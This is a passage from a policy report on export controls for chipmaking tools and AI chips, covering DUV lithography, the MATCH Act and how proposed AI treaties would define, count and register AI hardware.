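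Manufacturers also publish a larger figure, the "matched-machine" overlay, which applies when two different machines print the two layers. The NXT:1980i has a dedicated chuck overlay of about 1.6 nanometres and a matched-machine overlay of 2.5. An exporter who applied the 2.4 limit to the matched-machine figure would wrongly conclude that the machine was unlisted, so the entry has to specify the measurement as carefully as the nuclear suppliers' entry does for lathes.

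### How repeated exposure gets round the feature-size limit

In one exposure, an immersion machine cannot print parallel lines less than about 71 nanometres apart, centre to centre, which is twice the 35.7 nanometres that the formula gives. Advanced chips have much tighter spacing, which a factory can achieve by printing every second line in one exposure and the lines between them in another.

Overlay matters because a small misalignment between exposures may ruin the chip. If the gaps between the lines should be 20 nanometres wide and the second set of lines lands 3 nanometres too far to one side, the gaps will alternate between 17 and 23 nanometres. Each further exposure adds another chance of misalignment.

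Another method gets several lines from a single exposure. The factory prints a set of lines, coats them with a thin film and etches the film away from the flat surfaces, leaving a wall on each side of every line. It then removes the original lines, so two walls remain in place of each one. SemiWiki describes a version from a Samsung patent that uses two rounds of film to reduce the spacing from 78 to 26 nanometres without EUV. Deposition and etching machines perform most of these steps, so a factory can make finer patterns than its lithography tool can print.

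The American list long treated EUV as the technology that set the most advanced factories apart, since no immersion machine met the old test. Yet TechInsights found that SMIC had used repeated DUV exposure to make Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor at the "7-nanometre" level, a generation of manufacturing in which no part of the chip has to measure 7 nanometres. Tom's Hardware says DUV takes up to 34 patterning steps at that level, compared with nine for EUV.

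The extra steps take time and ruin chips. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry insiders who put the share of usable chips at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. At that rate, a factory must process twice as many wafers to get the same number of good chips. The article also cites a broker's analyst who thinks Chinese firms cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. Even so, *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, says China's DUV machines are "almost certainly" capable of printing millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. Both assessments can be true, because a government that wants AI chips badly enough can pay for the waste. The low yield also makes each additional machine more valuable to that government.

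### The Dutch, American and Japanese lists

These lists describe properties and do not name models, but manufacturers and the press have worked out where ASML's machines fall.

| ASML machine | Dedicated chuck overlay | Dutch control | American control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE series (EUV) | Not needed, since the wavelength decides | No sales to China since 2019 | Listed |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | 1.50 nm or less | Licence since September 2023 | Listed |
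| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.4 nm | Licence since September 2024 | Listed since late 2023, mainly for factories making advanced chips |
| NXT:1965Ci | Presumably above 2.4 nm | Outside the model-based controls | A weaker entry, 3B993, that restricts mainly who may receive it |

The Netherlands stopped ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019 and began requiring licences for the NXT:2000i and later models on 1 September 2023. Li (2023) reports that ASML obtained a licence to keep shipping those machines to Chinese customers until the end of that year.

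The United States went further that autumn by claiming authority over the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, Dutch machines with American parts. For almost a year, an ASML customer could need American permission for a machine that the Dutch government did not restrict. In September 2024 the Dutch added both models to their controls and took over the licensing, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter that draws on ASML's disclosures and opposes further American legislation.

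Selling the NXT:1980i requires a Dutch licence, but officials may still approve individual sales. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a group in Washington, that Chinese factories bought about 90 of these machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025. If that is right, sales in the first full year of the licence requirement were almost the same as the year before.

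Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its list in July 2023. The Japanese company Nikon is ASML's only established competitor in immersion machines, and Japan classifies these by broadly the same properties. Most of the 23 types, however, are for cleaning, coating and etching, where Japanese firms are also strong. The Japanese rules make exports easier to a group of friendly countries and require a separate licence for the rest. This is more diplomatic than singling out China but has much the same effect on a Chinese buyer.

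### Deposition, etching, measurement and packaging

Repeated exposure gives governments a reason to list the machines that deposit and etch films. The entries for these machines usually describe what a machine can do to a wafer. One American entry, for example, covers machines that etch holes less than 100 nanometres wide at the opening and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. It also includes details of the power supply and the wafer table, because a description of the holes alone might cover simpler machines.

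Some entries cover tools for making a particular product. HBM's vertical connections need tools that etch holes through silicon and fill them with metal, although packaging plants also use similar equipment for camera sensors and other ordinary products. Cryogenic etching machines, which work at very low temperatures, cut the deep, narrow holes in flash memory, and cobalt deposition machines make some of the finest wiring in processors.

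Measuring machines check whether layers line up and detect defects. A factory must measure a 2-nanometre overlay error to correct it, so these machines become more important as the number of exposures grows. The Netherlands added some of these machines to its export controls in April 2025.

### How many machines China already has

Published counts of ASML's machines in China range from over 300 to about 1,400 because they count different things.

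The lower figure covers only immersion machines. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft counts 343 that Chinese chipmakers imported from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, excluding multinational companies' factories in China. Of these, 270 are NXT:1980i machines, 22 are NXT:2050i and six are NXT:2000i. The total is based on imports, so it may include machines that no longer work. Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but says ASML's accounts are not detailed enough to confirm the yearly purchases.

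The higher figure comes from Shen Bo, ASML's president for China, who told TMTPost (2023) that the company would have installed nearly 1,400 "lithography and metrology machines" in the country by the end of 2023. That total covers measuring equipment and every kind of lithography tool installed since the first delivery in 1988, apparently including those in foreign-owned factories. Most of these machines could not make an AI processor.

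The gap also obscures how quickly the important group, immersion machines, grew. Subtracting the purchases of 2024 and 2025 from 343 leaves at most 164 of them at the end of 2023, so the number more than doubled while governments were tightening their lists. An AI treaty that capped or monitored such tools would need a register with the model and serial number of each machine, because a national total could cover very different sets of machines.

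### Controlling factories, parts and servicing

A tighter property test stops new sales but does not affect the machines China has already imported. Governments have three other ways to restrict chipmaking, and American legislators have combined them in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The bill's two versions contain the fullest recent attempt to define controlled chipmaking tools.

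One way is to restrict tools according to the factory that will receive them. The House version of the bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers plants in China and other "countries of concern" that make advanced processors or the denser kinds of memory. It exempts existing plants that remain foreign-owned, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. Under this approach, a carmaker's chip supplier can buy a tool that an AI chip factory cannot.

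The weakness of this approach is that tools can be moved and new companies can be set up. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that firms not yet under restrictions were receiving American equipment that restricted Chinese firms could not buy. It also found that Chinese companies were buying DUV tools that the rules barred only for named firms. A chipmaker can also buy a machine for older chips and later use it to make advanced ones. The Senate version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) covers every factory under common ownership with companies such as Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, and even firms that have a joint venture or research agreement with them. This would close many of the routes around the controls, but an exporter would have to investigate its customer's whole network of partners.

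A government can also control parts. DUV machines need lasers, lenses and precise wafer tables, and very few companies make good ones. ASML gets light sources from its American subsidiary Cymer and optics from Zeiss in Germany. Under the House version, officials must consider listing light sources, optics, lasers and certain power generators, among other components. Controls on parts affect the machines already in China and the Chinese firms trying to build their own. But parts are easier to smuggle than a machine the size of a bus, and many have ordinary uses.

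The remaining option is to control servicing. Both versions of the bill define it broadly, to include repair, calibration, software updates, remote advice and training. The company that sells a machine usually has the best technicians for it, and without them a factory will lose output to breakdowns and drifting settings. A treaty could therefore let technicians maintain a machine only while its owner admits inspectors. The nuclear lists have no exact equivalent, because the seller of a coolant pump has little influence once the buyer can repair it.

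Nobody outside ASML and its customers knows how long the machines would keep running without servicing. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist cited by Hindustan Times, expects Chinese owners to pass unserviced machines to Shanghai Aishengna, a company developing lithography tools. That company could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. A servicing ban might then reduce chip production for a time while helping a competitor learn how the machines work.

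### The MATCH Act's test of what China can make

The bill also defines equipment by who can make it. A tool or component counts as a chokepoint if American officials determine that no country of concern produces it in quantity with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. This test resembles the lower line in the Stanford study of computers, which showed what buyers could get despite the controls.

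The Senate version defines production as sufficient if it can meet 75 per cent of current demand from all countries of concern. With Chinese demand at about 90 immersion machines a year, that would require the capacity to make nearly 70 domestically. A Chinese tool is comparable if advanced chipmakers outside those countries would be just as willing to use it, considering its cost, speed, reliability and precision.

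The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna was leading mass production of immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools, with deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers planned for the same year. The first batch would probably fail both conditions of the availability test. Even if later machines passed, immersion tools would stay under control because each version of the bill also has a minimum list. The Senate's list includes all immersion DUV machines. The House's includes machines that meet entry 3B993 with one of its parameters disregarded, apparently the overlay limit, which has much the same result. The availability test can therefore add tools to the bill's scope but cannot remove immersion DUV machines, the most important ones.

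### What the bill would require of allies

Sponsors from both parties announced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. The bill would first require American officials to negotiate with allies that make chipmaking tools, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, which would have to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones. These controls include refusing licences for immersion DUV sales to anywhere in China, except to the exempt foreign-owned plants.

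| | Senate version, April 2026 | House committee version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for sales | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at the covered factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment |

If an ally did not align, the Commerce Department would have to control that ally's exports itself. The bill covers foreign machines that have any American content or contain chips that were presumably designed or made using American technology. Almost every modern machine would fit that description. Controls on an ally could end once it adopted matching rules, but officials would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

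The sponsors want to close the gap between the American and allied lists, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill. American toolmakers also complain that they lose Chinese orders to foreign competitors without any gain in security. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. Licensing by separate governments did not stop China from buying the machines in 2024 and 2025, which supports the sponsors on that one point.

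The Dutch government objects above all to another country deciding what a Dutch company may sell. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The European Commission has also called for Congress to drop the bill.

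ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29 per cent in 2025. IO+ puts the usual estimate of lost service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and the total sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML could also break Chinese law by obeying another country's. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions can face heavy penalties.

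Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing tools. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers account for more than 25 per cent of the chipmaking tools sold in their home market in 2026, compared with less than 10 per cent in 2021. But China's ambition to make its own tools predates the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* quotes Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that set targets for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. As with HBM, restrictions have probably both encouraged local suppliers and slowed them down, here by making foreign parts harder to get, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

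The bill would also affect products that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which cars and consumer electronics use in large numbers, and needs more DUV machines to expand that production. A ban on sales to the whole country blocks these purchases too, because officials do not trust buyers to use the machines only for older chips. A treaty might allow such sales if inspectors could check which chips a factory was making, but no government has negotiated the access they would need.

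By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed. Negotiators had softened the Senate's policy on servicing, so toolmakers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. They had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had passed it. Hindustan Times gives the allies' deadline as eight months, as in the House version, rather than the original bill's 150 days.

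## What published AI treaty drafts would list

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including from theft and smuggling. The signatories count "goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, and inputs used to produce them" as sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A customs officer could not use that wording to decide which chips are covered. Researchers outside government have tried to be more exact, in draft treaties with definitions and numerical limits.

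The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people until someone knows how to make it safe. The first of the draft's fifteen articles follows Article I of the NPT, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². A government with enough chips could break these limits in secret, so much of the draft covers finding, counting and monitoring hardware.

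### Definitions that wait for an annex

Scher and colleagues define an advanced computer chip as one made with a 28-nanometre process or anything finer. Factories introduced that generation around 2011.

AI chips are a subset of these, "designed primarily for AI computations". The definition expressly includes GPUs (graphics processors, including Nvidia's accelerators), Google's TPUs, and NPUs (small AI circuits like those in phones and laptops). Hardware not designed for AI "may" also count if it "can be effectively repurposed". AI chip manufacturing equipment means anything used to make, test, assemble or package AI chips, including lithography, deposition, etching and measuring tools.

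The draft has notes in square brackets where an exporter would need more detail. According to these notes, annexes would have to define AI chips and the listed equipment more precisely, but the annexes are unwritten. In Article VI, on production and trade, similar notes take the place of definitions of chip factories and "relevant hardware", and of the methods inspectors would use.

The AI treaty draft describes its numbers as guesses and points out that the NPT also left the details of inspection to later agreements. That is a fair precedent, but suppliers took more than three years, from 1971 to 1974, to agree on and publish a list for Article III.2. The AI draft gives governments 120 days after it takes effect to find and register every large group of AI chips. Negotiators would have to finish defining an AI chip before those 120 days began.

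The 28-nanometre threshold would also need a clearer definition. The name is not an actual measurement, and memory makers use different names from processor makers, so two governments could disagree about whether the same factory is covered.

### The line at 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues concede that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips. They therefore attach most duties to groups of chips and measure each group's total capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100 or 15,840 TPP. A "covered chip cluster" is any group with more than 16 of these:

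16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP

In ordinary units, that is 16 × 990, or 15,840, trillion 16-bit operations a second. (The number 15,840 turns up twice because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length, which is also 16.)

A government must make sure every covered cluster is at a site it has declared, where inspectors can monitor the cluster. The government must also register the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the register at least every 90 days.

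The figure of 16 H100 chips is based partly on how long a secret training run would take. An H100 performs up to 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve half of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations, where the approval requirement begins, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

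Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They still suggest the limit might have to fall to eight.

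Other thresholds are much higher. The American rule on remote computing starts at 12,000,000 TPP, about 47 times as high. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A limit that high would cover almost no one except the largest AI companies. MIRI's researchers want a lower limit to stop a government from hiding a training project in many small rooms.

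The same limit allows very different numbers of other chips.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips that stay within 253,440 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 16 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 107 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | About 5,280 | About 48 |

The B300 row depends on which number format is used to calculate TPP. The draft doesn't specify one, though an annex could do so in one sentence. The draft defines an H100-equivalent both as 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and as 15,840 TPP, which agree for the H100. But seven B300s together perform 15,750 trillion 16-bit operations a second, just inside the limit, while their TPP at 4 bits is 378,000, far above it.

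The wording also leaves a gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents. A covered cluster has more than 16, but Article V allows chips to stay unmonitored if they total less than 16. Nvidia's partners usually sell H100s in servers of eight, so a company that bought two servers would fall under neither provision.

Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a task together. That speed is higher than internet connections outside data centres provide. Someone could try to stay under the limit by spreading chips over many buildings and linking them slowly, as the builders of computer clusters did in the 1990s. The shared-task test would cover this, but an inspector would have to know what the chips were running. Read literally, the same-place test is too broad. If gaming cards count as AI chips,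 an internet café with fifty good gaming computers is a covered cluster even if its customers only play games.

### Transfers of chips and equipment

Article VI sets different rules for trade inside the agreement and trade with outsiders.

| Goods | Between parties | To countries and companies outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| AI chip manufacturing equipment | Consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
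| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Authorisation needed |

The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff, would authorise and track the restricted transfers. The Executive Council above it would begin with two members, the United States and China. Before approving an equipment sale, both would have to agree that the buyer was unlikely to divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

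Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because it stays useful for much longer. They worry most about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraws. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no country could accumulate enough to move quickly after leaving.

Under this draft, ASML would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell a machine to a factory in South Korea. The Dutch government already objects to American control over ASML's exports, and it would have no vote unless the council admitted the Netherlands. A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority. It keeps the risk assessment for equipment but drops the consensus requirement.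 Smaller supplier countries would be more likely to have a say, but the United States or China could be outvoted on a sale it considered dangerous, which would make it less likely to join.

The transfer rules depend on the definitions more than the cluster rule does, and some important goods are hard to place.

Article VI requires inspectors to monitor factories that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but HBM stores data and does not compute, so it is not obviously an AI chip. It is more likely to count as another advanced chip, which parties may sell to each other freely. If so, a party could import any amount of HBM and attach it to its own processors. Inspectors would have to find those processors at the factory, because no transfer would reveal them.

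The draft defines AI chip equipment by its use, but the same immersion lithography machine can print AI processors one year and car chips the next. Its sale needs the consent of both superpowers if it counts as equipment for AI chips, but nobody's consent if it counts as equipment for other advanced chips and the buyer is in a member country. Any buyer would therefore have a reason to say its factory makes car chips.

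Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, probably could not sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which the IAEA inspects its facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Article VI would also need amending, because its presumption of denial applies to anyone outside a member state, which on a plain reading includes TSMC.

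Article V also sets no minimum quantity. It requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before "any planned transfer of AI chips, whether domestic or international". If gaming cards count, a student selling one second-hand would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval. This is plainly unintended, since the accompanying notes describe monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent, but the article omits that threshold. The Zangger Committee's memoranda avoid the same problem by exempting small amounts of uranium and thorium.

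Scher and colleagues cite Article III.2 of the NPT as a precedent for an embargo on outsiders. Their quotation leaves out the safeguards condition, under which suppliers can sell even to countries that never joined the treaty. The AI draft mostly reserves the goods for members, although outsiders could still rent computing from monitored data centres. As Scher and colleagues note, this gives countries a strong reason to join, but it also means that inspectors would never enter a non-member country to check imported chips.

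### Four products under the definition of an AI chip

The definition of an AI chip combines a test of what the maker designed with a test of what a buyer could do with the product. The table applies both tests to four products. It also applies the nuclear test, adapted to cover products that the maker "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) for AI data centres.

| Product | "Designed primarily for AI computations" | "Can be effectively repurposed" | Adapted EDP test |
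|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPU, such as the H100 | Yes | Not needed | Yes, though the maker could argue |
| Gaming card, such as the RTX 4090 | No | Yes | No |
| Phone processor | No, though part of it is | Hardly | No |
| Switch for linking accelerators | Probably not | No | Yes |

The H100 is the easy case, although it also has circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for weather and physics. Under the nuclear phrase, a manufacturer might claim to have designed the chip for both AI and science. The word "primarily" works better because officials can ask which use brings in most of the sales.

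The RTX 4090 fails the design test because Nvidia designed it for games, but it passes the repurposing test because Chinese workshops have mounted its processors on server boards. An EDP test would leave the card off the list until someone modified it. The draft's inclusion of "GPUs" is confusing because, read literally, it makes every graphics processor an AI chip, even the one in a cheap laptop.

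Phone processors pose the opposite problem, because hardly anyone would say that their makers designed them primarily for AI, but they contain NPUs, which the draft names. A phone's NPU might perform 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 280 TPP. At that rate, it would take more than 900 phones to reach the cluster limit, and there would be no practical way to train a large model on them. But a warehouse full of new phones would exceed the limit if each processor counted. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large HBM capacity and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Phone processors also have such circuits, though much smaller ones. HBM is the clearer sign, but gaming cards and Groq's inference chips don't have it.

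A network switch passes data between accelerators and does little or no arithmetic, so it is not an AI chip. The draft puts networking equipment in a wider category, "AI hardware", but Article VI sets no transfer rule for that category. Yet fast switches are among the things that let many accelerators train a large model together, and some manufacturers build them for that purpose. The nuclear test works well here because it covers parts designed for a certain kind of plant, even if they don't do the plant's main work. A reactor's coolant pump is on the trigger list although no chain reaction takes place in the pump.

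If the nuclear suppliers had used a repurposing test in 1976, it would have covered the ordinary inverters that Pakistan was buying for its centrifuges. But the word "effectively" in such a test has no fixed meaning. Buyers can repurpose almost any processor if they accept enough expense and delay, so an exporter would need a numerical threshold to know when to stop checking.

### Belfield's agreement and the 2023 compute cap

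*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) follows the NPT more closely. Its proposed Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of the best data-centre AI chips to any state until that state met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency.

The condition is stricter than the one in Article III.2. Belfield would judge the whole country by whether it regulates the training of the most advanced AI models and lets the agency check. This is closer to the full-scope safeguards that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 1992.

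He would build the agreement in four phases:

- Members give each chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
- Each holder becomes responsible for its chips until it passes them on, and auditors make random checks.
- Manufacturers add security features to the chips. For example, a chip could answer a coded message, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was.
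- Members withhold chips from states that stay outside.

Belfield expects the threat of withholding chips to work because stockpiled chips quickly lose value. A company that cannot buy the next generation falls behind within a few years, so the supplier's influence lasts as long as chips keep improving. This argument is weaker for memory, which stores well, and does not apply to lithography tools a factory already has.

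Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would reward smuggling and encourage countries to build their own chip industries. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could also resent a system that divides countries into those that may have the chips and those that may not. China might see the agreement as hostile, but Belfield replied that existing controls denied China advanced chips altogether, while his agreement would offer a way to get them. That reply has been weaker since January 2026, when the United States began considering licences for the H200. China would now have to accept inspectors to obtain chips that Washington has been willing to license without inspections.

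Belfield relies on the American export rules, rather than a list entry of his own, to say which chips are state-of-the-art. Drawing on earlier work with colleagues, he estimates that these make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The 28-nanometre category in the MIRI draft is far wider because it includes ordinary chips that the drafters want to keep from countries outside the agreement.

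The earliest of the three drafts has the loosest definition of hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and require regulation of those above 10²¹, the "Danger Threshold". It defines "advanced hardware" as powerful chips "that can be used to build artificial intelligence systems above the Danger Threshold". Governments would report the amount and location of large concentrations of this hardware. The articles on general obligations and enforcement contain no list of items and no rule on exports.

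This definition closely follows the treaty's purpose, since weaker chips would be covered without a new entry if governments lowered the Danger Threshold because training had become more efficient. But the definition has no time limit. At half its peak 16-bit speed, one H100 performs 10²¹ operations in about 23 days and one RTX 4090 in about ten weeks. The draft counts 32-bit operations, which would take longer. A slower processor could reach the same total with more time or more copies. Only the word "powerful" excludes ordinary computers, and exporters could not use a datasheet to determine whether a chip meets that description.

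### Model entries for accelerators, memory and tools

The entries below illustrate how an annex could fill these gaps. No government has proposed them, and they appear in no published draft. The performance figures for chips and memory come from American rules or press reports about those rules, and the small quantities are examples.

| | Accelerators | High-bandwidth memory | Lithography tools |
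|---|---|---|---|
| What is listed | Processors with a TPP of 4,800 or more; also those with 1,600 or more if performance density is at least 5.92 or memory bandwidth exceeds 1,400 GB/s | Stacked DRAM with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre | Tools that print wafers with light below 193 nm in wavelength; also 193 nm tools with a numerical aperture of 1.07 or more |
| How to measure it | Dense arithmetic, in the number format with the highest score, including speed that software could unlock | Always by the area of the stack, whatever package it comes in | The manufacturer's specification for the lens |
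| Small quantities free of control | 15,840 TPP to one buyer in any 12 months | 10,000 GB/s to one buyer in any 12 months | None |
| Condition of supply | The buyer's country registers the chips and admits inspectors to any covered cluster | The buyer declares every accelerator it builds with the stacks | The tool stays at a registered site, and technicians service it only while inspectors have access |

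The accelerator entry has no purpose test, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by calling a chip a gaming or inference product. The H100 is on the list because of its TPP, and the H20 because of its memory speed. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that measures of memory and of links between chips are too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger, and should only inform further checks. That is reasonable for a limit on training, but a treaty also intended to limit the running of large models would have a wide gap without a memory test.

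A phone's 280 TPP is far below every limit in the accelerator entry. The RTX 4090 exceeds one of them, but the small-quantity rule lets a household buy three a year without paperwork, since their combined 15,840 TPP (3 × 5,280) is within the rule's limit. The rule's weakness is that seventeen people could each buy one H100 and put them together in a covered cluster. Sellers would have to record even exempt sales of such chips so that someone could notice the combined purchases.

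The memory allowance limits total bandwidth, not the number of stacks. Its limit of 10,000 gigabytes a second covers eight stacks of HBM3E or three of HBM4, which is enough for a laboratory to test a design. Both allowances apply to any 12-month period, which avoids the New Year loophole in the heavy water entry.

The lithography entry drops the constant K from the American formula and states a numerical aperture directly. With K at 0.25 and a wavelength of 193 nanometres, a feature size of 45 nanometres corresponds to an aperture of about 1.07. Dry machines reach about 0.93 and immersion machines 1.35, so there is a margin on each side. With the number fixed in the entry, officials could not add a whole class of machines by changing a technical note, as they did in 2023. The drawback is that the entry covers every immersion machine, including those that make car chips. The treaty would control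 these machines through access to the factory, so a carmaker's supplier would have to accept inspectors.

None of the three entries covers network switches. A fourth entry could borrow the nuclear lists' wording and cover switches "especially designed or prepared" to link listed accelerators, perhaps with a minimum speed. Proving that a switch was designed for this purpose is easier than proving the same for most nuclear parts, because such switches often have connections that fit only one company's accelerators.

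### Few makers and many users

Belfield argues that AI hardware may be easier to control than nuclear equipment because fewer companies make it. Each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have 1 to 3. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

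The comparison favours AI somewhat, because it sets every good on the dual-use list against the narrowest points in chipmaking. A list that included etching machines, ordinary memory and boards for gaming cards would cover many more makers. Belfield also expected in 2024 that the concentration would last for the foreseeable future, which looks less certain now that Chinese firms are testing their own HBM and have reportedly begun producing immersion tools. Still, EUV tools and the best processors come from fewer companies than the Zangger Committee ever had to deal with, and a handful of governments could apply a list to these goods before they leave the factory.

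But those governments would all have to agree. Belfield counts the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries that matter. Of these, VOA names only the United States, Japan and South Korea among the signatories of the November declaration. If the Netherlands refused, any agreement would leave out EUV tools, and no other supplier could replace them.

The nuclear comparison is weakest when it comes to buyers. Reactor parts are mostly civilian too, but only a few hundred power stations and laboratories buy them, and a centrifuge rotor has almost no use outside uranium enrichment. AI accelerators go to banks, hospitals, universities and film studios as well as AI companies. American officials received requests to sell 3.4 million of them to China alone within about half a year, whereas the IAEA carried out 3,136 field verifications in all of 2023. Inspectors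 could not visit chips one by one, so both Belfield and the MIRI researchers concentrate on registries and large clusters. The more civilian users there are, the more groups will also complain to their governments about a wide definition of controlled chips.

Lithography tools resemble nuclear equipment much more closely than AI accelerators do. Very few companies make them, few factories buy them, and each machine is large and expensive and stays where its owner installs it. Equally few companies make HBM, and they sell it mainly to the companies that design accelerators. A nuclear-style trigger list would therefore suit tools and memory better than finished chips, which end up with so many owners that the treaty would depend on finding the clusters.

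## How an AI treaty could update its lists

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents works as its drafters intended only while chips and training methods stay roughly as they were when the limit was set. Both improve every year, and the two kinds of improvement are reasons for a treaty body to move the limit in opposite directions.

### How quickly the numbers go out of date

The speed of Nvidia's top accelerator rose from 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2020 (the A100) to 2,250 trillion in 2025 (the B300). It grew about 48 per cent a year, doubling every 21 months. If the trend continues, a single chip will equal 16 H100s in about 2030. The B300's extra 4-bit circuits raise its TPP, so by that measure growth was 61 per cent a year and the date would be late 2028.

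Nvidia planned to move faster than either trend. In March 2025 it announced a product for 2027, Rubin Ultra, that would put four large processors in one package and perform 100,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. That comes to 400,000 TPP, or about 25 H100-equivalents. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, a single Rubin Ultra would count as a "covered chip cluster".

Training methods have improved even faster than chips. Scher and colleagues cite Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. The table applies those rates to a cluster of 16 H100s that nobody upgrades. Today the cluster would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans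 training.

| Computing needed halves every | Useful training per day after three years | Time to match a run that takes two years today | Limit that would offset the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 times as much | 4 months | 2.7 H100-equivalents |
| 8 months | 23 times as much | 1 month | 0.7 H100-equivalents |
| 5 months | 147 times as much | 5 days | 0.1 H100-equivalents |

If the treaty limited the number of chips instead of their total speed, the gain would be even larger. After three years, 16 new chips would be about 3.3 times as fast as 16 old ones, so the 23 in the middle row would become about 74.

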